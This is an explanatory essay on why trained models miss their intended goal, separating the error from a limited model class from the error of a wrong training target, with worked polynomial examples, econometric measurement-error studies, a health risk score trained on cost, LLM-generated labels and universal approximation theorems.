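# Two reasons a trained model misses its goal: a limited model class and a wrong training target

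## What are the two errors, and how do they add up?

Machine learning builds a computer program from examples rather than hand-written rules. The developer chooses a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Each example pairs an input with a label, the answer the function should give for that input. The input might be a photograph and the label the word "cat", or the input might be the opening of a sentence and the label the next word. A loss function measures how far each output is from its label, and a training procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss over the examples. The resulting function is the trained model.

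Trained models often fall short of what their designers wanted, and the shortfall can have two sources. The model class may be too limited, so that no setting of the parameters gives the right answers. Or the labels and the loss may measure something other than what the designers wanted, so that even a model that fits them perfectly has learned the wrong thing. The difference matters in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, because spending more money seems to fix only the first error. A developer can buy a larger model, but it is much less clear that they can buy better labels, or that they would recognise them.

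Suppose a hospital wants a program that estimates how ill a patient is from their medical record. The *goal*, or intended function, maps each record to the patient's true severity of illness. Nobody can write this function down, though doctors would agree that some answers come closer to it than others. The hospital does know what each patient's treatment cost, and it uses these costs as labels. With unlimited records and no restriction on the form of the function, training on these labels with the usual squared loss would produce a function that gives the average cost of patients with a given record. This is the *training target*, the function that would minimise the expected training loss if the developer could choose from all functions.

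A given design, or architecture, can represent only the functions that some setting of its parameters produces. This set of functions is its *model class* (also called its hypothesis class). If the hospital uses a weighted sum of age and past admissions, its model class contains only weighted sums of those two inputs. It excludes a rule that gives past admissions more weight for older patients.

The *class gap* is the distance from the best function in the model class to the training target. Here, it is how far the best weighted sum is from average cost. The *target gap* is the distance from the training target to the goal, which here is the difference between cost and illness. It appears, for example, when two equally ill patients have different bills because one lives too far away to come in often.

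### The loss helps to set the target

The training target depends on the loss function as well as the labels. Suppose that three patients have identical records, so the model must make the same prediction for all of them, and that their treatment cost 0, 0 and 10 thousand dollars. Squared loss adds up the squared errors, and the mean, 3.33, minimizes it, with a total of 66.7 compared with 100 for a prediction of 0. Absolute loss adds up the sizes of the errors, and the median, 0, minimizes it, with a total of 10 compared with 13.3 for a prediction of 3.33. Switching from squared to absolute loss therefore moves the target from 3.33 to 0.

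Bottou and Bousquet (2007), in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, define the best function as the one that gives, for each input, the answer with the lowest expected loss over the labels that occur with that input. Changing the loss can therefore change the target.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows how badly this can mislead people. It simulates a highly volatile asset price and compares three forecasters over 100,000 forecasts. A "statistician" knew the process that generated the prices and always gave the true mean. An "optimist" always answered 5, and a "pessimist" always answered 0.05. Under squared error the statistician did best, with an average of 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. Under absolute error the pessimist did slightly better than the statistician, 0.96 to 0.97. Under relative error, which divides the miss by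 the forecast, the optimist came first. The prices were skewed, with many small values and a few large ones, so the median was well below the mean (0.455 of it). A forecaster who had the statistician's knowledge but reported the median would have scored 0.86 on absolute error, better than all three.

*Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) makes the same point about forecasts of armed conflict. When outcomes are skewed, different forecasts usually minimize squared and absolute error, so a request for the "best" forecast must also specify a loss or a statistic.

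Gneiting also identifies exactly which losses are minimized by predicting the mean. Under mild conditions, these are the Bregman functions, which have the form φ(y) − φ(p) − φ′(p)(y − p) for a prediction p, a label y and a convex function φ. Setting φ(p) = p² gives the squared loss (y − p)². Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) note in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* that a Bregman divergence can also express cross-entropy, the loss used to train most classifiers and language models. Cross-entropy is larger when the model gave less probability to the label that occurred, and its training target is the true frequency of each label for each input. For a language model, that is how often each word follows a given passage in the training text, whether or not the text is true.

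### Four steps from the trained model to the goal

With a target in place, the way from a trained model to the goal runs through three intermediate functions:

trained model → best fit to the training examples → best function in the model class → training target → goal

The first error in the chain is the *optimization error*. Training changes the parameters gradually and stops when time or money runs out, so it rarely reaches the values that fit the examples best. The second is the *estimation error*, which exists because the number of examples is finite. For instance, the weighted sum that best fits ten thousand patients differs somewhat from the one that would best fit all patients. The last two are the class gap and the target gap.

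Statistical learning theory had long studied the class gap and the estimation error as a pair, calling the class gap "approximation error". Bottou and Bousquet added the optimization error as a further term. Let L be the expected loss, the average over all the cases that could come up and not only those in the training set. Write m for the trained model, s for the best fit to the sample, c for the best function in the class and t for the training target. Then

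L(m) − L(t) = [L(m) − L(s)] + [L(s) − L(c)] + [L(c) − L(t)].

The sum is exact because the middle terms cancel. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses the same sum and marks all three brackets as zero or greater. That is right for the estimation error and the class gap, but the optimization error can be negative. The function s has the lowest loss on the training examples, but another function within reach may have a lower expected loss over all cases. A training run that stops short of s can therefore end at a function with a lower expected loss than s, and developers sometimes stop early for this reason. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures the optimization error on the training examples, where it cannot be negative, and accepts an upper bound instead of an equality. It also cautions that the lengths of the line segments in the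 usual diagram of these errors do not equal the errors.

A developer has some control over each of the three brackets. According to Bottou and Bousquet, a larger model class typically lowers the class gap and raises the estimation error, more examples lower the estimation error, and a tighter tolerance in training lowers the optimization error. All three changes take more computing time. When examples are scarce, the developer trades the class gap against the estimation error. If computing time is scarce instead, it can be better to optimize less precisely and process more examples.

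The target gap does not appear in the sum. By definition, no function has a lower expected loss than the target t, so a model that matched the goal exactly would score no better on the training loss than t, and usually worse. Maier and colleagues conclude that a bound on the training loss does not carry over to the goal. A model can be close to optimal on the training loss, and the bound would still not limit how far it is from the goal.

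### One word for two gaps

Researchers in different fields use "misspecification" for different gaps, so it is easy to misread a paper from another field. In *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014), a linear model is misspecified when the average label is not a linear function of the inputs. In *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a model class is misspecified when no member of it is exactly correct. Both definitions describe the class gap.

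Maier and colleagues instead mean that the objective is misspecified relative to the goal the developer has in mind. They call this a "second type of error", which would remain even if the optimization error, the estimation error and the class gap were all zero. Bengio and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), use the term goal misspecification when the training objective does not accurately capture our intentions or values. For systems that learn from a score, or reward, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the score misspecified when it ranks outputs differently from the developers' true objective. This standard is looser than requiring the score to be close to the true one. For example, adding ten points to every output's true score would not change the ranking, so the resulting score would not count as misspecified.

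The two meanings of "misspecified" call for different remedies. A statistician who hears that a model is misspecified may well try a richer model, but a richer model does not fix an objective that is misspecified in the alignment researcher's sense.

Alignment researchers have a second pair of terms that divides the four-step chain at nearly the same place. Maier and colleagues use "outer misalignment" for the target gap and "inner misalignment" for everything between the trained model and the target. Bengio and colleagues likewise equate goal misspecification with a failure of outer alignment. They distinguish it from goal misgeneralization, in which the reward is correct but the system learns a different goal that matched it throughout training. Goal misgeneralization belongs mainly to the estimation error, since both goals fit the training examples.

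### A worked example

Let the input x be a single number, spread evenly between −1 and 1. The goal is x², but the labels are x² + 0.5x. This is a *systematic label error*, one that depends on the input, so more data won't remove it. Random noise that averages to zero at every x would not change the target, and its effect would vanish with enough data. The loss is squared error. Data are unlimited and training is exact, so the estimation and optimization errors are zero. The distance between two functions is their average squared difference over the inputs.

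The training target is the average label at each x, which is x² + 0.5x. On this range, x and x³ average 0, x² averages 1/3, and x⁴ averages 1/5. These averages are enough to calculate the errors.

If the model class contains only straight lines, the best slope is the average of x times the label, divided by the average of x², which gives 0.5. The best intercept is the average label, 1/3. So the trained model is 1/3 + 0.5x, which fits the linear trend in the labels but none of the curve.

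- Its class gap is the average of (x² − 1/3)², which is 1/5 − 2/9 + 1/9 = 4/45, or 0.089.
- The target gap is the average of (0.5x)², which is 1/12, or 0.083.
- Its distance from the goal is the average of (1/3 + 0.5x − x²)², which is 31/180, or 0.172.

Here the two gaps add up exactly.

If the class contains all quadratics, it includes the training target, which is itself a quadratic. The class gap therefore drops to 0, and the trained model is x² + 0.5x, which is 0.083 from the goal. A richer class, such as cubics, polynomials of degree 100, or any network that can represent the target, would give the same function and so the same distance from the goal.

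A developer who watched only the training loss would see none of this. The quadratic has a training loss of zero. The goal itself, x², has a training loss of 0.083 on these labels, only slightly below the best straight line's 0.089.

The two gaps also differ in that the best model in a limited class can depend on which inputs the data contain. Ding's textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows this for the same curve, x², with purely random noise in the labels. The best line is flat at a height of 1/3 for inputs from −1 to 1, −1/6 + x for inputs from 0 to 1, and −1/6 − x for inputs from −1 to 0. Buja and colleagues show that in linear regression generally, the slope of the best line depends on the inputs when the true relation is not a line. If the model class includes the target, the best model doesn't depend on the inputs, because one function is best at every input.

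### When the gaps do not add

If the labels are still x² + 0.5x but the goal is 0.5x, the designers want only the tilt, and the curve is a mistake in the labels. Training uses only the labels and the loss, so it returns the same models as before. The best line, 1/3 + 0.5x, differs from the goal by a constant 1/3, so its distance is 1/9, or about 0.111. The quadratic comes from a richer class and fits the labels exactly, but it does worse than the line because it differs from the goal by x², which gives a distance of 1/5, or 0.2.

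Adding the gaps would have predicted something quite different for the line: 0.089 for the class gap plus 0.2 for the target gap, 0.289 in all, against a true distance of 0.111. The explanation is the one that schoolchildren learn for triangles. Squared lengths add when the two sides meet at a right angle, and otherwise they need a correction. Write c for the best function in the class, t for the training target, g for the goal and E for the average over inputs. Then

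E[(c − g)²] = E[(c − t)²] + E[(t − g)²] + 2E[(c − t)(t − g)].

The first two terms on the right are the class gap and the target gap. The last is the cross term, which is negative when the model's errors against the labels tend to cancel the labels' errors against the goal. In this example, c − t is 1/3 − x² and t − g is x², so the cross term is 2(1/9 − 1/5) = −8/45, or −0.178. The three terms add up to 0.111, the model's total error against the goal.

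The label error x² is the sum of the constant 1/3 and the remainder x² − 1/3. A straight line can fit the constant but none of the remainder, so only the constant affects the trained model. In the earlier case, where the goal was x², the label error was 0.5x. This is itself a straight line, so restricting the model to straight lines removed none of the label error, and the cross term was zero.

The correction can also make the distance from the goal larger than the sum of the two gaps. Suppose the goal is again x² but the labels are 0.5x², which have half the curvature. The best line for these labels is flat at 1/6. Its class gap is 0.022 and the target gap is 0.05, but its distance from the goal is 0.117 because both errors flatten the curve.

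| Labels | Goal | Model class | Class gap | Target gap | Cross term | Distance to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² + 0.5x | x² | lines | 0.089 | 0.083 | 0 | 0.172 |
| x² + 0.5x | x² | quadratics | 0 | 0.083 | 0 | 0.083 |
| x² + 0.5x | 0.5x | lines | 0.089 | 0.2 | −0.178 | 0.111 |
| x² + 0.5x | 0.5x | quadratics | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.5x² | x² | lines | 0.022 | 0.05 | 0.044 | 0.117 |
| 0.5x² | x² | quadratics | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

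Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) proved a general form of the case in which the restriction helps. Their paper, *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studies strong models that learn from the labels of weaker ones. The theorem requires that the goal lie in the model class and that the class be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two members is also a member. The distance from the trained model to the goal is then at most the target gap minus the class gap, which they call the "misfit" because it measures how badly the model fits its labels. For the goal 0.5x, the bound is 0.2 − 0.089 = 0.111, and the line's distance from the goal is exactly 0.111.

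The trained model c is the point of the class closest to t. If the lines from c to t and from c to g formed an acute angle, a small step from c towards g would bring the model closer to t. The class is convex, so that step would stay inside it, and c would not be the closest point. The angle is therefore at least 90 degrees, so the squared distance from t to g is at least the sum of the squared distances from c to t and from c to g.

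Mulgund and Pabbaraju extend the result from squared loss to Bregman divergences, and through them to classification with cross-entropy. They point out that the strong model's class may not be convex in most practical settings. For classification, they relax the convexity condition by using mixtures of k models, which adds an error term that vanishes as k grows. Charikar and colleagues get a convex class by following the common practice of training only the last, linear layer of a network already trained on other data.

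The other condition is harder to rely on. In the first example, the goal x² was not a line, so the theorem did not apply and restricting the model to straight lines only added error. To predict that a restriction will filter out label error, a developer has to know something about the shape of that error, and could often use that knowledge to correct the labels directly.

The polynomials suggest that scaling up machine learning models removes the class gap but leaves the target gap. Larger models have richer classes, so they come closer to the function that the labels and the loss define, but that function stays just as far from the goal. Scaling could also increase the total error, since moving to a richer class raised it from 0.111 to 0.2 when the goal was 0.5x. But a polynomial model whose class contains its target exactly, and which learns from only one set of labels, differs greatly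 from a modern AI system. For neural networks, whether scale removes the class gap depends on how close a network of affordable size can come to its training target. Whether the target gap persists depends on whether label errors remain in a model that has already learned a great deal from other sources.

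## How did econometricians learn to tell the two errors apart?

Economists encountered both errors long before anyone trained a large neural network. Econometrics is the branch of economics that estimates relationships from data. Its basic tool is regression, which fits a function that predicts an outcome, such as a worker's wage, from inputs such as age or years of service. The fitted function can have the wrong shape, a class gap that econometricians call functional-form error. The recorded wages can also differ from the true ones, which they call measurement error in the outcome. When this error is systematic, it creates a target gap, because the regression estimates the average recorded wage at each input, which differs from the average true wage the economist wants.

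Economists found that more flexible functions corrected the error from a limited model class but did not reduce the error from a wrong training target. To find the second error, they had to collect better measurements.

### A line fitted to a curve

Wages usually rise fast early in a career, level off, and sometimes fall before retirement. A straight line fitted to wages by age therefore predicts too much for the youngest and oldest workers and too little for those in between. Plotted against age, the residuals (the differences between actual and predicted wages) form an arch.

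The oldest remedy is to add a term, such as age squared, which lets the fitted line curve. Series regression adds more terms as the sample grows. Nonparametric regression drops the formula and might, for example, average the wages of people of nearly the same age. All of these reduce the class gap but increase estimation error. Econometricians also came to treat a fitted line as an approximation to an unknown function, which is the subject of White's *Using Least Squares to Approximate Unknown Regression Functions* (1980).

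Often a researcher cares about only one part of the function. Someone who studies a training course wants its effect on wages, and needs age, region and occupation only as controls, because people who took the course may differ in these ways from people who did not. Robinson's *Root N Consistent Semiparametric Regression* (1988) uses a model in which the variable of interest has an ordinary coefficient and the controls enter through an unknown function. The coefficient measures how the outcome changes with the part of the variable of interest that the controls cannot predict. To estimate it, the researcher predicts wages from the controls, predicts course attendance from the controls, and regresses the unexplained part of wages on the unexplained part of attendance.

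*Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016) uses machine learning for both predictions. Machine learning methods smooth their estimates to avoid fitting noise, so if the researcher predicts only wages, some of the effect of age ends up in the estimated effect of the course. With both predictions, the remaining bias depends on the product of their errors, so it is small when each error is fairly small. Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025) add in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* that researchers who use the method depend less on assumptions about the function's shape and can use text or images as controls.

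None of these methods changes the outcome variable. If the recorded wages are wrong, double machine learning gives a good estimate of the course's effect on recorded wages, which may differ from its effect on actual wages.

### Error in the outcome

Let y* be the true outcome, y the recorded one and u the error, so that y = y* + u. With enough data, the slope from regressing y on an input x is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. Since y is a sum, the slope splits in two:

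Cov(x, y)/Var(x) = Cov(x, y*)/Var(x) + Cov(x, u)/Var(x).

The first term is the slope from regressing the true outcome on x, and the second is the slope from regressing the error on x. If the error is unrelated to x, the second term is zero and the estimated slope is right on average, though less precise. If the error rises or falls with x, the slope shifts by Cov(x, u)/Var(x), however large the sample.

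Textbooks long assumed that errors in the target were of the harmless, "classical" kind. *Measurement error in survey data* (Bound, Brown and Mathiowetz, 2001) describes classical errors in a variable as uncorrelated with its true value, with the true values of the other variables in the model, and with any errors in those variables. Any other error is non-classical. Economists who accepted the classical assumption worried about errors in inputs rather than targets, because even pure noise in an input pulls its slope towards zero.

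Suppose, as a non-classical case, that each year of service adds exactly one dollar to a worker's hourly pay. If x is years of service and y* is true hourly pay above the starting wage, then y* = x. In a survey, workers understate their pay by 30 cents for each year of service and also make random errors, so the recorded value is y = 0.7x plus noise.

A linear regression returns a slope of 0.7. A fully flexible method also returns 0.7x, because that is the average recorded value at each x. Workers with ten years of service report 7 dollars on average, but their true figure is 10. If the slips have a standard deviation of one dollar and service has one of five years, a survey of 10,000 workers gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.696 to 0.704 for the slope. A larger survey makes things worse in one respect, because it narrows the interval around the same wrong number.

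### Why no test on x and y can reveal it

The residuals in this example show no arch or other pattern, and the fitted line predicts new survey answers as well as any function could, because many different truths produce exactly the same data. In each row below, e stands for the same random noise.

| True outcome y* | Error u | Recorded outcome y |
|---|---|---|
| x | −0.3x + e | 0.7x + e |
| 0.7x | e | 0.7x + e |
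| 0.7x + e | 0 | 0.7x + e |
| x² | 0.7x − x² + e | 0.7x + e |

Anyone can add a row to the table by choosing any function g and calling g(x) the truth and y − g(x) the error. The joint distribution of x and y, meaning how often each pair of values occurs, is the same in every row. A statistical test is calculated from the observed pairs, so its possible results have the same probabilities in every row, and it cannot tell the rows apart. A larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of that one distribution. Data can reveal functional-form error, however, because the curve that the line misses is a property of the joint distribution.

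Andrews, Chen and Tecchio (2025), in *The purpose of an estimator is what it does*, state this difference in general terms. They treat an econometric model as a set of permitted pairs, each combining a value of the economic quantity of interest with a distribution of the data. A model is *statistically misspecified* if none of its pairs contains the actual distribution of the data, and *econometrically misspecified* if the true pair is missing. Statistical misspecification always implies econometric misspecification, but the reverse does not hold. In the wage example, a model that equates the slope of the records with the true effect pairs a slope of 0.7 with an effect of 0.7. It can therefore fit records with a slope of 0.7, even though it leaves out the true pair, a slope of 0.7 and an effect of 1. Their own example is an experiment in which random assignment fails in a way that distorts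 the conclusion but leaves no statistical trace.

The same paper shows that when a model does not fit the data, choosing an estimator also means choosing what to estimate. Ordinary and weighted least squares differ only in how much each observation counts, and in large samples they agree if the true relation is a line. If it is a curve, "the two simply estimate different things", just as the best line through x² changed with the range of the inputs.

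Economists already seem to act as if they accept this. Andrews and colleagues reviewed 36 papers in the *American Economic Review* from 2020 to 2024 that used the generalized method of moments, which picks parameters so that averages implied by a model match averages in the data. In 22 of the papers, the model had more averages to match than parameters, so the data could contradict it. Only 3 papers reported the standard test for such a contradiction, and 14 of the 22 gave no results using the weights on the averages that would produce the most precise estimates if the model were right. Several used weights chosen by hand, often with the purpose of the estimate in mind.

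A researcher can use this to check functional form by fitting the model with different weights and seeing whether the estimates change. The check cannot detect outcome error. In the wage example, every way of weighting workers by their years of service gives 0.7, and that agreement might falsely reassure the researcher.

Econometricians cannot tell the two errors apart from x and y alone. Outside knowledge can make this possible, such as knowing that a negative wage in a record must be wrong, and so can another measurement of the same outcome.

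### Checking the answers against payroll

In the 1980s economists began to obtain that further measurement for the survey data that much of labour economics relied on. *Measurement Error in Cross-Sectional and Longitudinal Labor Market Surveys* (Bound, Brown and colleagues, 1989) used interviews with workers at one large manufacturing company, along with the company's payroll records. Interviewers spoke to 418 workers in 1983, and in 1987 they interviewed 341 of them again and added 151 others. *The Extent of Measurement Error in Longitudinal Earnings Data* (Bound and Krueger, 1989) matched the answers that 2,924 men and 465 women gave to a national survey with the earnings their employers had reported to Social Security.

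The earnings reports were fairly accurate. Bound and Krueger estimated that true variation made up 82% of the variation in men's reported earnings and 92% in women's. But the errors were not classical, because in both data sets high earners tended to understate their earnings relative to low earners, a pattern called mean-reverting error. Bound and colleagues calculated that this pattern would make the effects of other variables on earnings look 10% to 17% smaller than they are. The errors also tended to fall with years of service in some comparisons and to rise with schooling, so the distortion depends on which effect a researcher is studying. Workers answered other questions much less accurately. For example, they reported barely a third of the unemployment spells in the company's records.

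A *validation sample* is a set of cases with both the ordinary record and a trusted one. Researchers can use it to correct an estimate as well as to detect an error. The error shifts the estimated slope by an amount equal to the slope from regressing the error on x, and researchers can run that regression in the validation sample because they can observe the error there. Suppose the economist in the wage example obtains payslips for 500 randomly chosen workers. Regressing report minus payslip on years of service gives a slope of about −0.3. Subtracting this from the survey's slope gives 0.7 − (−0.3) = 1, the true effect.

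Using the 500 payslips to correct the survey gives a more precise slope than using the payslips alone. Suppose true wages also vary for reasons unrelated to service, with a standard deviation of 5 dollars. The payslips alone then give a slope with a standard error of about 0.045. The correction only has to estimate the pattern in the reporting errors, which vary much less than wages, so with 100,000 survey answers the corrected slope has a standard error of about 0.01. This advantage shrinks as the survey answers get noisier, and if they are noisy enough, the survey adds nothing.

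The method requires representative validation cases, which random selection ensures, and a measurement the researcher can trust. Bound and colleagues treated the payroll figures as true partly because they saw no way to relax that assumption without making a less plausible one.

### A risk score trained on cost

The imaginary hospital that used treatment costs as a label for illness has a real counterpart. Many American health systems use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a widely used product of this type. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

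The software used a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict total medical spending in the next. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for enrolment if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration. The researchers had the scores, spending and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They could therefore compare the software's predictions with both spending, which was the label, and the patients' medical records, which were much closer to the goal.

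The software predicted cost, its training label, well. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, which at the median score were 5,147 dollars for Black patients and 4,995 dollars for White patients. But the scores reflected health poorly. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. This happened because costs measure the care patients receive, which can be less than the care they need. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients generated 1,801 dollars less in costs per year. When the researchers simulated a version with no racial gap in health at a given score, the Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

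To see how much the choice of label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models the same way, each on a different outcome. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3 percent.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
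| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model is best at predicting the outcome it was trained on. The researchers judged the three models' overall performance to be similar, yet the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first to the last. A developer who looked only at the usual accuracy measures could have defended any of these labels.

The software's maker then repeated the analysis on its own data from 3,695,943 patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It kept the same data, inputs and training process but replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

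This is probably about as close to a pure target gap as a real product gets. The cost model may well have had some class gap too, since a well-calibrated model is not necessarily the best predictor of cost. But a more powerful model would have followed spending more closely, and spending was lower for Black patients than for equally ill white patients. The new label, a count of chronic conditions, is not the goal either. It is one measure of health among many, and the programme existed partly to save money, which made cost a defensible choice.

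The choice was also convenient because insurers already hold spending data. In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (2017), Mullainathan and Obermeyer had warned that health data measure both the inputs and the outcome imperfectly, so an algorithm can reproduce and even magnify existing mistakes. In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (2021), they argue that bias from a mismeasured proxy is harder to detect than other kinds of algorithmic bias.

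Because the label was wrong, adding inputs could also make a model worse. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) trained two models to predict cost, using synthetic records that Obermeyer's group had released to mimic the originals. One model used 150 inputs, while a smaller one used 128, leaving out past spending and demographics. The smaller model found more patients with at least three chronic illnesses at every programme size.

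Their explanation is clearest for crime, where arrests serve as a label for offences. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one who lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to end in an arrest. A model that uses neighbourhood as an input correctly predicts more arrests for this person, which wrongly suggests more crime. If the neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, leaving it out makes the model worse at predicting arrests but better at predicting crime.

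Dropping an input shrinks the model class to functions that do not vary with that input. This can bring the model closer to the goal, just as the straight line came closer than the quadratic in the polynomial example. The general rule in Zanger-Tishler and colleagues is to drop an input if, given the other inputs, its correlations with the label and with the truth have opposite signs. Developers usually cannot compute the correlation with the truth because they have not recorded the truth. If the label differs from the truth only by independent noise, extra inputs generally help.

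### Outcomes labelled by language models

Economists now often use a language model to produce the outcome variable, for instance by labeling the topic of a bill in Congress. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) apply the older theory to this practice in *Large Language Models*. As in the wage example, the bias in a regression that uses the model's labels as the outcome equals the slope from regressing the model's errors on the inputs. They prove that labels with guaranteed high accuracy can still bias a regression, and that labels avoid bias in every possible regression only if they match the trusted measurement everywhere.

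Even highly accurate yes-or-no labels can bias estimates. *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels* (2026) notes that errors in such labels can never be classical, because a true 1 can only be mislabelled as a 0, and a true 0 only as a 1. If a labeller gets a random 5% of the 1s and 5% of the 0s wrong, every measured difference between groups shrinks by a tenth. Errors that depend on the group are worse. Suppose two parties introduce equal numbers of bills, 2% of each party's bills concern fisheries, and a model finds all of one party's fisheries bills but only half of the other's. Its labels are 99.5% accurate, yet they would make one party appear to introduce twice as many fisheries bills as the other. The same paper cites earlier work that found substantial bias from classifiers with error rates below 1%.

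Ludwig and colleagues tested how much the choice of labeller matters. They had several OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-5-mini, label 10,000 bills by topic under a variety of prompts, then related the topics to facts about the sponsors, such as party. The estimates varied substantially across models and prompts. In a second test, with news headlines about companies, changing the model or prompt could reverse the sign of the estimated relation between the labels and stock returns. Newer models are much stronger and probably make fewer mistakes, but the size of the remaining bias will be unknown until someone compares their labels with trusted ones.

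Human annotators had already labelled the bills, so the researchers could test the correction too. They drew 5,000 bills, revealed the human labels for 250 of them, and repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of model, prompt, topic and sponsor characteristic. The uncorrected estimates were substantially biased in most combinations. The corrected estimates were close to unbiased throughout, and their 95% confidence intervals contained the right answer about 95% of the time. The corrected estimates were also more accurate on average than estimates from the 250 human labels alone. Results were similar with 125 human labels.

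Later papers disagree about what to do when no trusted labels are available. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) deals with machine-made inputs. It adapts a method from experimental economics that uses a repeated measurement to correct the first, and it gets the repetition by splitting the data at random. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) covers outcomes as well, and replaces the validation sample with at least three imperfect labels for each case, from different people or models. Such methods must restrict how the errors are related, because three labels with the same error are no more informative than one. Ludwig and colleagues doubt that language models can meet this condition, since their training data overlap and their errors are correlated.

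*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) studies a model's labels of who received a treatment, and recommends that people who check the labels by hand not see the outcome. In its application, correcting the cases the model had missed removed all of the bias, while correcting the false positives removed none.

All these corrections require that a right answer exists. When a concept is vague, Ludwig and colleagues suggest comparing the model's labels with those of experts and studying the disagreements to work out what the concept means. They object to defining the quantity of interest as whatever a particular model outputs, because economists care about the concept and not about the model's answers. Such a definition removes the target gap only by equating the goal with the training target.

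## What do universal approximation theorems guarantee?

Economists who doubted that a relationship was linear could add more terms to their models as their samples grew. Neural networks take this approach much further, and the usual argument that they have eliminated the class gap rests on the *universal approximation theorem*.

The simplest network it covers has one hidden layer. Each of the layer's N units multiplies the inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed curve σ, called the activation function. The network's output is a weighted sum of what the units produce:

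g(x) = c₁σ(a₁·x + b₁) + c₂σ(a₂·x + b₂) + … + c_Nσ(a_N·x + b_N)

Training adjusts the a's, b's and c's. Suppose σ is continuous but not a polynomial, and the inputs come from a closed, bounded set K, such as all photographs of a given size with brightness between 0 and 1. Then for every continuous function f on K and every tolerance ε > 0, there are a width N and values of the a's, b's and c's for which g(x) is within ε of f(x) at every x in K.

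In the theorem, the width N comes after the function and the tolerance, so it can depend on both. The guarantee therefore applies to the family of networks of all widths. A trained network has one fixed N, and there are always continuous functions that it approximates with large error, for example because they rise and fall too many times.

George Cybenko proved a version for S-shaped activation functions in 1989, and Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White published a similar result the same year. In 1993 Moshe Leshno and colleagues showed that networks with one hidden layer are universal if and only if their activation function is not a polynomial, as Landgrebe and Smith (2026) state in *Why machines will still not rule the world*.

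A network with one hidden layer and a polynomial activation is not universal, because adding width does not raise the degree of its output. If σ(z) = z², for example, the output is at most quadratic however wide the network is, so it can't approximate x³ better than the best quadratic does. Adding layers does raise the degree. A second layer of squaring units produces polynomials of degree 4, a third produces degree 8, and polynomials of high enough degree can approximate any continuous function on K. Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning*, prove more generally that, under mild conditions, a type of network that can grow in depth as well as width is universal if and only if it contains some operation other than weighted sums and added constants.

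### Building a function out of steps

*Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Halverson, 2026) explains why the theorem works with the sigmoid, a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A large weight on the input makes the rise so steep that the curve is nearly a step. Subtracting a second step slightly further along leaves a bump, and a row of bumps with the right heights can approximate any continuous curve.

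This construction also lets us count the units. Suppose f has one input between 0 and 1, its slope is never steeper than 1, and the tolerance is 0.01. We can divide the range into 50 pieces of width 0.02 and give each piece the value of f at its midpoint. No point is more than 0.01 from a midpoint, so the error stays within 0.01. A staircase with 50 levels has 49 steps, so it needs about 50 units. A tolerance ten times smaller would take about ten times as many units.

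With two inputs the pieces are squares, and there are 50 × 50 = 2,500 of them. With ten inputs there are 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷. A small greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, and the number of pieces has 1,332 digits. (The bumps also become more expensive. One unit makes a step in a single direction, so marking out a square takes four steps and a second layer to combine them.)

Smoother functions need fewer units. To approximate a function of d inputs within a tolerance ε, standard methods need a number of units that grows like ε^(−d/s), where the smoothness s is roughly the number of derivatives the function has. With ten inputs and a tolerance of 0.01, ignoring constant factors, that is 10²⁰ units for s = 1 but only 10,000 for s = 5.

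Kratsios and colleagues argue that smoothness is still too crude a measure, because it ignores how easy a function is to compute. For example, one function takes the lengths of all the roads between k towns and returns the shortest route between every pair. Based on smoothness alone, approximating it to within error ε would need a network whose size grows like ε^(−ck²) for some constant c. But a textbook algorithm solves the problem with about k³ additions and comparisons, and the size of a network that imitates it step by step grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

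### Barron's rate

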